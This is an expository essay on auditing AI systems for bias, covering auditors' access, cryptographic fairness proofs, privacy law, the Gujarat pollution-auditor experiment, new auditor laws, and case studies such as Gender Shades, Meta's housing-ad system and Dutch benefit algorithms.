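In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps auditors. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups, then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate each gap. They varied how much of the classifier's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make (from 4 to 100) and how large the auditing network was.

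Extra queries reduced error much more than access to the model's internals did. With a fairly large auditing network, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone and is mainly limited by having too few of them. With selection rates near 50%, an auditor needs about 4,800 applicants in each group to get the margin of error down to 2 percentage points, and access to the internals does little to reduce that number.

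The result was different when the auditor had to judge whether the answers it received were genuine. An auditor that saw only decisions did no better than guessing. Access to the raw score and all the internal layers raised average performance to about 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is still too weak to justify accusing a vendor.

These classifiers had five inputs and learned from synthetic data, whereas a language model that reads CVs is much more complicated. Goyal and colleagues also tested whether auditors could measure a gap, not whether they could explain it. Still, the findings suggest that an auditor who wants an accurate impact ratio should bargain for complete records of real decisions ahead of access to the weights. An auditor who has to find the cause of a gap, or who doubts the vendor's answers, has a much stronger reason to insist on seeing the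 model's internals.

### Why source code is not enough

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing a system's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that it is fair. In a machine learning system, the code mostly describes how the model learns, and the weights contain what it learned. A CV screener's code might only multiply each detail of a CV by a weight and add up the results. A reader couldn't tell whether a career break lowers an applicant's score by ten points or not at all, or whether the company runs the code it published. And an auditor can run a name-swapping test without reading any code.

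Google told the European Union in 2021 that there "will always be better methods" than direct access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It is probably right for many bias tests, but "always" is too strong. The auditors who inspected pymetrics found that a data scientist could upload a model without testing it, which they probably would not have learned by querying the system.

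Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford objected more broadly in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people who can see inside a system may not understand it, and may have no power to change it even if they do. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) gives an example of the first problem. Researchers gave evidence about a model's internals to a language model that was writing audit reports. It used the evidence, but its claims were less well grounded and it misused evidence more often. The reports could still look plausible even when the researchers made the internal evidence invalid by shuffling it. A human specialist might do better, but a regulator who reads the finished report would have the same trouble telling good evidence from bad.

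### The case for public disclosure

When an audit is confidential, everyone else has to trust the auditor, whereas public disclosure lets people the company did not choose check the work. ProPublica published the data behind its analysis of COMPAS, and a later researcher found an error in how ProPublica had counted reoffending, which would probably have gone unnoticed if the data had been kept secret.

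*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes how companies can influence an audit without putting anything false in it. pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit results, so a rejected applicant who read them could not discuss them freely. Some vendors may also insist on reviewing a report before publication.

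To check a bias audit, the public needs the number of applicants and the number selected for each group and each job, the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and the version of the software, but not the model's weights. A company can publish this information without revealing how its model works, although it would have to combine very small groups to avoid identifying people. Publishing the model and its training data as well could expose people's job applications, let competitors copy the model, and help applicants learn to write whatever the software rewards.

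Auditors can inspect the rest under controlled conditions. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run tests remotely on a model they cannot copy, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, with legal penalties for leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, where a leak could do more harm than one about a CV screener. An AI company's own staff may be a greater risk than its auditors, since rivals constantly try to recruit them. Trade secrets therefore justify controlling auditors' access, but they give companies little reason to refuse it and even less to suppress the results.

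### Is the audited version the one in use?

A vendor may update its model the week after an audit, and an employer may switch on features the auditor never saw. Systems can also look better under audit than in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes query results as faithful to how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor's queries go to the same model, with the same settings, as the applicants' CVs.

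Logs let an auditor check whether the version in use makes the same decisions as the version that was audited. Suppose a vendor records the input, output and software version for every decision. The auditor picks 200 of last month's decisions at random and runs their inputs through the audited version. If the version in use decides 2% of cases differently, the auditor has about a 98% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If the system is a language model whose answers vary from run to run, the vendor would also have to record the random choices, or the auditor would have to compare many runs.

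The vendor could still leave embarrassing decisions out of the log, so an auditor should also collect results from applicants, who have their own copies of what they submitted and what they were told. Verma and colleagues list logs and technical documentation among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so European auditors should eventually have more evidence to examine.

### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

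Cryptographers have proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to check a model without showing it to anyone. A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Here the secret is the model, and the procedure has three steps.

1. The company commits to a model by publishing a short code calculated from its weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the model, and the company can't later claim that it belongs to a different one.
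2. The company proves that the committed model meets a particular measure of fairness.
3. For each real decision, the company can prove that the committed model made it.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the second step. Its main measure is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive outcomes. It calculates a limit on this gap from the model's weights, the average of each characteristic in each group of applicants, and how far individuals differ from that average. In the simplest case, a model that gives two points per year of experience will produce an average gap of two points between groups whose average experience differs by one year, whoever the individuals are. The obvious alternative, running the model on a public dataset and proving that every output is correct, is slow, and its result applies only to that dataset.

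The method has become much faster. According to Zhang and colleagues, the earlier system in *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) needed several minutes for a network with 130 parameters. FairZK took 343 seconds for one with 47 million. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a more flexible system, which works for any classifier that produces scores, as long as the company can prove each output. Proving each output is difficult for large language models. The fastest method that Zhang and colleagues cite took 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving one output for each of 2,400 applications, the average for a pymetrics position, would take 25 days.

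Even a perfect proof relies on summary facts about applicants that it doesn't verify. Zhang and colleagues suggest using census statistics, but applicants for a warehouse job in Ohio don't resemble the national population. If the company instead calculates the facts from its own private records, it can prove that the calculation is correct, but not that the records are accurate or complete.

The company also chooses the measure. A model that advances 4% of men and 1% of women looks very good under statistical parity, because the gap is three percentage points, but its impact ratio is only 0.25. FairProof uses a third measure, individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results. A model can satisfy that and still reject far more women than men if the women's CVs differ in ways the model penalises. A claim that a model is "proved fair" therefore means little unless the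 company names the measure and the limit.

Proofs are a more promising answer to the version problem. If a company commits to the audited model and proves that this model made each later decision, the company can't quietly swap in another one.

### Measuring bias under privacy law

Measuring bias against an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The ban doesn't cover sex or age, so a European vendor can test for gender bias more easily than for racial bias. A vendor that has never asked about ethnicity can't calculate an impact ratio for it.

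Guessing ethnicity from names tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool advances 50% of one ethnic group and 36% of another of the same size, an impact ratio of 0.72. If the guesses are right 80% of the time for both groups, each guessed group includes some members of the other, and the apparent selection rates are 47.2% and 38.8%. The measured ratio is then 0.82, so the tool seems to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Guessing doesn't avoid the law either, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that information revealing such characteristics indirectly has the same protection as information revealing them directly.

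Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also secure the data, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

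That last condition complicates independent audits, because a vendor can use the exception to measure its own bias but not to give the records to an outside auditor. The auditor could write the test and have the vendor run it, which protects applicants' privacy but leaves the vendor in control of the data. The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties, would have extended the exception to more systems and companies, so auditors should check the amended text. In any version, the exception only permits a company to use the data, and applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity.

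### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor with full access may still hesitate to report what it finds if the company can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

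Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

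The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
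- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a spotless result. For particulates, one of the air pollutants, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the law but ordinary audits caught only 7%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

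About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants had most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity and kept its harshest penalties for the worst readings. In 2015 Gujarat required random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price.

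### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

*Outsider Oversight* cites the experiment as evidence for paying AI auditors from a common pool. That is reasonable, but the researchers introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed, so central payment without checks might do much less. They found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

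AI audits have much the same conflict of interest, since employers in New York also choose their own auditors. Checking an auditor's work could be easier in AI, because a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same records without visiting a factory. One New York auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which a spot check would soon have caught.

But Gujarat had three things that bias auditing mostly lacks. Its law set a limit for each pollutant, so everyone knew what a false pass was, whereas New York's law sets no limit on the impact ratio. Auditors and checkers in Gujarat measured the same substances in the same way, but two bias auditors may group jobs differently and both follow the rules. Gujarat's regulator also punished plants, while New York's enforcement has been too weak to deter many employers.

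Spot checks would also miss some kinds of bad audit. They could catch a factory auditor in Gujarat inventing a number, but a bias auditor who wants to please a client can pool the data across jobs, or leave out disability, and still report correct figures. To prevent this, whoever assigns the auditor would also have to set the scope of the test.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers a system in which public bodies appoint private auditors. It predicts fewer conflicts of interest but more bureaucracy and delay, and suggests that private auditors may get less access than a public authority would. An auditing firm could still have a conflict of interest if it sells other services to the company it audits. These problems seem manageable for hiring tools. A city could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random, charge employers a fixed fee and have a second auditor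 recalculate the results of one audit in five.

### The new rules on auditors

No major AI audit law has gone as far as Gujarat did. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Neither requires anyone to get an audit, though StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements".

| Law | Who needs an audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Does it concern bias? |
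|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The audited company may do both | It doesn't mention bias |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | The audited company may do both | Only if another state law makes bias controls necessary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most capable models, every year from 2028 | The developer arranges the audit | No, it concerns catastrophic risk |
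| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines, every year | The platform does both | In part, through platforms' duty to assess risks of discrimination |

SB 813 requires a state agency to develop, by January 2028, criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows the audited company to pay its auditor the market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't reserve places for civil rights lawyers or rejected applicants, though the agency may consult labour and consumer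 groups.

AB 1405 is stricter about auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, and their reports must state any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. That disclosure would help readers of a bias audit, but the auditor must give the report only to the client and need not publish it. The law covers audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". California's civil rights regulations encourage bias testing without requiring it, so it is unclear whether the law covers a voluntary bias audit.

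An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the client once the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods like the one the legislature removed, along with public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest.

Of the three American laws, only the Illinois one requires companies to undergo an audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) dates the first audits to 2028. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It could become a model for bias audits, but it does not directly help rejected job applicants.

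The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering bias. Platforms must pay for a yearly audit, and the auditor must not have sold them related services in the previous year or accept a fee that depends on the result. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. A platform may hire the firm that already audits its accounts, and that firm might hesitate to write a negative report if it could lose both contracts. The act also doesn't cover ordinary hiring software. The EU's AI Act does, but it lets vendors of this software carry out the required assessment themselves.

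California's rules resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat before the experiment. A ban on paying for a particular result doesn't stop a company from choosing a more lenient auditor next time. AB 1405 lets California's agency adopt further standards on auditors' independence, and random checks of auditors' work would be a good first step.

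## Whether finding bias leads to its removal

Even when an auditor finds bias and is free to report it, the company has to change its system to remove the bias. Researchers have seldom gone back to check whether companies did so.

To show that an audit reduced bias, a researcher has to measure the bias in the same way before and after, and also track similar unaudited systems, because bias can fall for other reasons. Suppose a hiring tool's impact ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.85 in the year after an audit. If similar unaudited tools went from 0.72 to 0.82 in the same year, the audit probably accounts for only about 0.03 of the gain. The comparison also helps because auditors tend to choose systems that look bad. Some of those look bad partly by chance, and they tend to do better on a second test even if nobody changes them.

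Someone also has to test again later, because developers retrain their models and the applicants change. The Gujarat experiment had a randomly chosen comparison group and measured pollution about six months after the last audits. No AI case has evidence nearly that strong, but some have part of it.

### Gender Shades

The best-known bias audit of commercial AI products is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. It used pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but IBM's misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, the highest error rate of the three. For the same group of women, The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* gives error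 rates of 34.5% for Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, and 20.8% for Microsoft.

The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two more companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same error, August 2018 |
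|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. The new versions narrowed the gap by making fewer errors on darker-skinned women's faces, without becoming less accurate on anyone else's, and overall error fell too. The drops are far too large to be due to chance.

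The last two rows can't serve as a control group, because nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error might have fallen from 50% to 31% in the same period, or it might not have changed. The named companies also differed from these two in other ways, since the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name. The audit had reached Kairos too, and its founder had responded publicly. The named companies may already have been working on better versions, particularly IBM, which released its update only 66 days after receiving the results.

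Still, the audit probably had some effect. IBM and Microsoft mentioned it when they announced their new versions, and the biggest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group it had singled out. In August 2018, the two companies it had not named did about as badly on this group as the named companies had the year before.

The repeat test also provided a check on IBM's own result, which had made the repair look nearly complete. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, but it had counted only answers to which its program assigned at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17.0% for the same group.

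It is unknown whether the repairs would have lasted. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender-guessing feature.

### Face recognition since then

Guessing someone's sex from a photograph is a different task from recognising who they are, which is what police forces and border agencies want, and an improvement in one need not carry over to the other. In 2019, after the companies had made their repairs, NIST reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from most of the industry. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, the algorithms wrongly found a match 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms did much better than others, so the gap was not inevitable.

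NIST has since made this an ongoing test and publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth for each algorithm that developers submit. The best algorithms now miss very few genuine matches in any group. False matches are still the larger problem. In NIST's 2022 report on how to summarise such differences, false match rates again varied much more between groups than missed match rates, and were high for women, older people and people born in West Africa or parts of Asia. In its 2024 tests of software that estimates age from a face, errors were almost always larger for women.

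A large ratio between two tiny error rates can matter a lot in a search. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different white men once in 100,000 comparisons and two different Black women once in 2,000. If the police compare one photograph with 10,000 others, the search will return an average of 0.1 false matches for a white man and five for a Black woman.

*Gender Shades* probably led three companies to repair one feature, but it did not rid face recognition of bias. Auditors who want to achieve that need to test the task police use face recognition for, at the same settings.

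### The health-cost algorithm

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, drew on the records of almost 50,000 patients at a large hospital to examine one widely used product. The product gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3%.

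The score predicted well how much a patient would cost, and it didn't use race. The hospital used it to identify sick patients, assuming that sicker people cost more. They do, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, in part because Black patients have less access to care. The software therefore rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Among patients at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that if the hospital had selected equally sick people of both races, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

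An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong, since the predictions were about equally accurate for both races. The researchers found the problem because they could compare the score with a second measure of need, taken from diagnoses and test results.

The researchers then contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the maker changed what the software predicted from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

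This is stronger evidence that a repair works than the face study provides. Both versions scored the same patients, so a change in the patients or in medicine can't explain the difference. But the test used past records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals switched to a corrected version, or whether more sick Black patients got a nurse's phone number as a result. The 84% also depends on counting diagnosed conditions. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their illnesses never reach the records, and the corrected score would still rate those patients too low.

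The paper did not name the maker, but newspapers soon identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the parent company and told it to stop using the product unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. By then, the maker had already worked with the researchers on the repair. It may have helped that nobody had to collect new data or give up accuracy, because the health information was in the same records.

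### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Meta's software selects which of them do. From 2019 onwards, researchers bought pairs of ads with the same settings and found that the software's selection was skewed by sex and race even when the advertiser's choices were neutral. A 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance made Meta change some of its targeting tools, but a later outside audit found that the bias persisted.

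In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, and the two sides settled within a week. The department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, records a penalty of $115,054, which was the most the act allowed but a trivial sum for Meta. The valuable part of the settlement was Meta's promise to build a new system, which it calls the Variance Reduction System.

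The system compares the people who could have seen a housing ad with the people who saw it. "Variance" means the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another for the two to match. If half the eligible audience are men and men get 40% of the showings, the variance is 10%. Each time someone opens Facebook, it runs an automatic auction to choose which ads to show. When an ad's variance grows, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids so that the group that has seen too little of it sees it more often. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

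The settlement sets a pass mark, which most bias audits lack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the final targets for ads shown more than 1,000 times. Variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of these ads by sex and for 81.0% by race. The settlement also set targets for a stricter limit of 5%.

#### What the reviewer could confirm

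The outside reviewer is the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), found that 77.2% of larger ads were within the 10% limit by race. By the summer of 2024 the share was 85.5%, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), and Meta had met every target.

In both reports, the difference between Meta's figures and those of the reviewer, Guidehouse, is 0.0%. This match is limited evidence because Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse did test Meta's method on made-up data and found, for example, that the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy tended to make Meta's results look worse. But it ran no ads of its own. The first report begins in January 2023, when the system already existed, so the two reports show progress but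 not how bad the bias was before the system was introduced.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's own account, reports significant improvements over the old method in simulations and live tests. Outsiders needed a way to check these results without Meta's data.

#### What independent researchers found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination by buying each ad twice and labelling one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Real housing ads can't run without that label, so they used other ads whose audiences they expected to skew by race or sex, such as one for a hair product aimed at Black women and one for golf. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex, and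 spent $20 on each ad.

Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target from the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads may look closer to the target than they were. But the raw figures also changed a lot. Black users' share of the hair ad's showings fell from 60–65% to 43–44%.

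This comes nearer to the standard than any other case of a deployed AI system here. Comparing the same ads with and without the repair shows that it has an effect, but its effect on people looking for a home is less clear. With the system on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each thousand people reached cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair ad, both groups saw less of it. Philosophers call this levelling down. For example, if an ad that reached 600 men and 400 women now reaches 380 of each, the gap has closed without making any woman better off.

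The settlement allows this because it measures how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a plain-language account of the study from the campaign group Upturn, gives the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women get equal numbers of showings, so the variance is zero. The system also checks race and sex separately. If half of an ad's showings went to white men and half to Black women, both checks could come out perfect even though no Black men or white women had seen it.

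The targets also count each ad equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues took a sample of about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures, and asked what would happen if Meta left the largest 19% uncorrected, as the target for race permits. Those ads accounted for 79% of all showings. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this, but Guidehouse could check, and they recommend that it do so.

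Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without court-approved targets. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, Black users got 55–60% of the showings, closer to their share without the system than to their share for housing. This was only one ad, but the same software seems to have worked much better where a court could enforce a target.

Under the settlement, Meta reduced what it had promised to reduce. The side effects were avoidable, since Imana and colleagues reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system, by splitting the advertiser's budget between groups. A better target would have been based on the number of people reached, with a requirement that the total not fall. The agreement provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026 and guarantees no outside check after that on whether the gain has lasted.

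### Two Dutch benefit systems

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. For about ten years it used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. Students received higher risk scores if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. None of these is an ethnic characteristic, but students from migrant families are more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents.

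In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that almost all the students whom lawyers were defending against fraud findings had a migration background. The education minister suspended the profile. The accounting firm PwC then investigated the checks, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit compared DUO's selections with the national statistics office's figures on migration background, because DUO held no data on ethnicity. Both found that the checks had fallen more heavily on students with a migration background. The government apologised in March 2024, and that November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

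Here the audits led to redress. The profile was already gone when the auditors reported, so the audits didn't cause its removal, but without them the government would have found it harder to deny or admit what had happened. Repayment is worth a lot to a student who wrongly lost a grant, but it came after a decade of checks. Verma and colleagues warn that when auditors examine a system only after deployment, its harms can spread before anyone repairs it, and this case is a very clear example.

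Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city hoped it would be fairer than caseworkers and lead to fewer people being investigated. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in 2025, with unusual access to the model and its test results. The city left out nationality and sex as inputs, consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and tested the model for bias before using it.

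The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Because measures of fairness conflict, the city had to choose which to aim for, and it chose to spread wrongful suspicion evenly. It gave different weights to past cases in the training data, and the gap in the test results shrank. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

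The repair failed because the correction worked on old cases but not on new ones. A vendor that had stopped after the first retest could have honestly reported that it had found bias and corrected it. The pilot still succeeded as an audit, because it kept a biased model out of general use, but it did not make welfare checks fairer. Caseworkers went on choosing cases as before, and the welfare recipients who had opposed the model from the start remained subject to any biases the caseworkers have.

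### When exposure is enough

Sometimes a company changes its system simply because others have noticed bias in it. In September 2020, Twitter users posted examples of the site's automatic cropping software keeping a white face and cutting out a Black one. The company's researchers tested the software and reported that it departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. In 2021 Twitter began showing most pictures uncropped.

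Removing Twitter's automatic photo cropping also removed its bias, which is clear without a control group. Twitter gave up very little, because few people had ever wanted a machine to crop their photographs and showing the whole picture was an obvious alternative. A company whose only product is a CV screener would give up much more by withdrawing it.

The clearest evidence on whether exposing bias removes it comes from human referees in professional basketball. In May 2007, American newspapers reported a study that had found referees calling more fouls on players when the refereeing crew was of a different race. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Devin Pope, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers (2018) found that this bias disappeared after the reports. It had continued in the seasons between the original data and the reports, so it wasn't fading by itself. The league said it had not changed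 referees' training or incentives, and the researchers concluded that the referees had probably corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

The study had no comparison group of referees who hadn't heard the news, so something else in 2007 could have contributed. Even if the researchers are right, the result carries over badly to AI. A referee who reads about a bias can watch for it in the next game, but a model keeps giving the same scores until its developer finds out what to change and retrains it. Publicity also fades, and hiring decisions aren't made in front of a crowd. Awareness might help a recruiter who uses an AI tool a little, but only if the recruiter sees the people the tool rejected.

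### Audit washing

Critics of the audit business say that a weak audit is worse than none. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, argue that a poor audit can give false assurance and hide the problems it was supposed to reveal. A company that has "passed" can show the result to customers, journalists and lawmakers, who then stop asking questions. The vendor statements about New York audits quoted earlier fit this criticism. Meta's case is subtler, because every Guidehouse report that Meta had met its targets was correct, yet a reader could easily have taken it to mean that more people were seeing housing ads.

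Still, even a weak audit leaves a record. Employers published their New York audits, so researchers could show how little the audits proved. Imana and colleagues used Guidehouse's own reports, which describe each column of data Meta hands over, to work out what Guidehouse could and could not check. If Meta had only promised to do better, researchers would have had no definition of variance to criticise.

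This reply is sound but incomplete, because a record is useful only if it contains something to check, such as the raw counts for each group. A certificate that shows only the word "pass" keeps reassuring people for as long as the vendor displays it. Records can also disappear, as happened when New York employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

The effect of a weak audit depends largely on what it replaces. If the alternative was no information, a thin public report is a small gain. If a regulator would otherwise have investigated, or a court accepts the report as a defence, the audit protects the company and leaves rejected applicants worse off. Lawmakers could avoid most of this damage by requiring reports to include the raw counts and by giving companies no legal protection merely for having been audited. Some companies would still issue misleading press releases.

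### What the repairs had in common

The cases differ in most respects, but it seems to have helped that everyone could identify the target, the test was repeated, engineers knew how to fix the problem, and doing nothing had negative consequences for those responsible.

| Case | Target | Repeat test | Known fix | Cost of doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Three named companies | By outsiders, after 15 months | Probably more varied training pictures | Embarrassment beside rivals | Errors fell sharply |
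| Health-cost software | One maker, at first unnamed | By the maker, on past records | Predict health as well as cost | Regulators' letter, after the repair | Bias fell 84% on paper |
| Meta's housing ads | Meta | Every four months, plus outside tests | Adjust the bids | A court could enforce the targets | Variance fell, and so did reach |
| Dutch student grants | DUO | No test of a repaired profile | Stop using the profile | Political scandal | Withdrawal and repayment |
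| Smart Check | Amsterdam | A pilot on new cases | None that held | Political risk | Dropped before general use |
| Twitter's cropping | Twitter | Not needed after withdrawal | Show the whole picture | Ridicule | Withdrawn |

This sample is small and makes audits look more effective than they are, because researchers write up the audits that had consequences, while cases where a vendor ignored a bad result go unreported. The pattern can suggest what helps, but it can't be used to estimate how often audits work.

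Knowing how to fix a bias may matter more than campaigners tend to assume. Amsterdam had goodwill, public attention and about half a million euros to spend, but it still couldn't keep bias from returning. The maker of the health software had to change only one thing, and the researchers had told it which. In hiring, nobody yet knows why pymetrics' games led to lower recommendation rates for Black applicants in some jobs. An employer could adjust the tool to improve the ratio without knowing the cause, but Amsterdam's experience suggests testing the correction on new applicants before relying on it. If the correction doesn't hold, the employer should stop using the tool for that job.

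A repeat test is much cheaper than a fix and easier to put into a contract. It should use the same measure as the first audit, on people who applied after the repair, and someone other than the vendor should run it or at least recalculate the result. IBM's 3.5% and 17.0% show what can happen otherwise. The test also has to measure whether anyone is better off. For a hiring tool, that means publishing how many people from each group advanced as well as the ratio between them. Otherwise, a vendor could raise a ratio of 0.72 to 1.0 just by rejecting more men.

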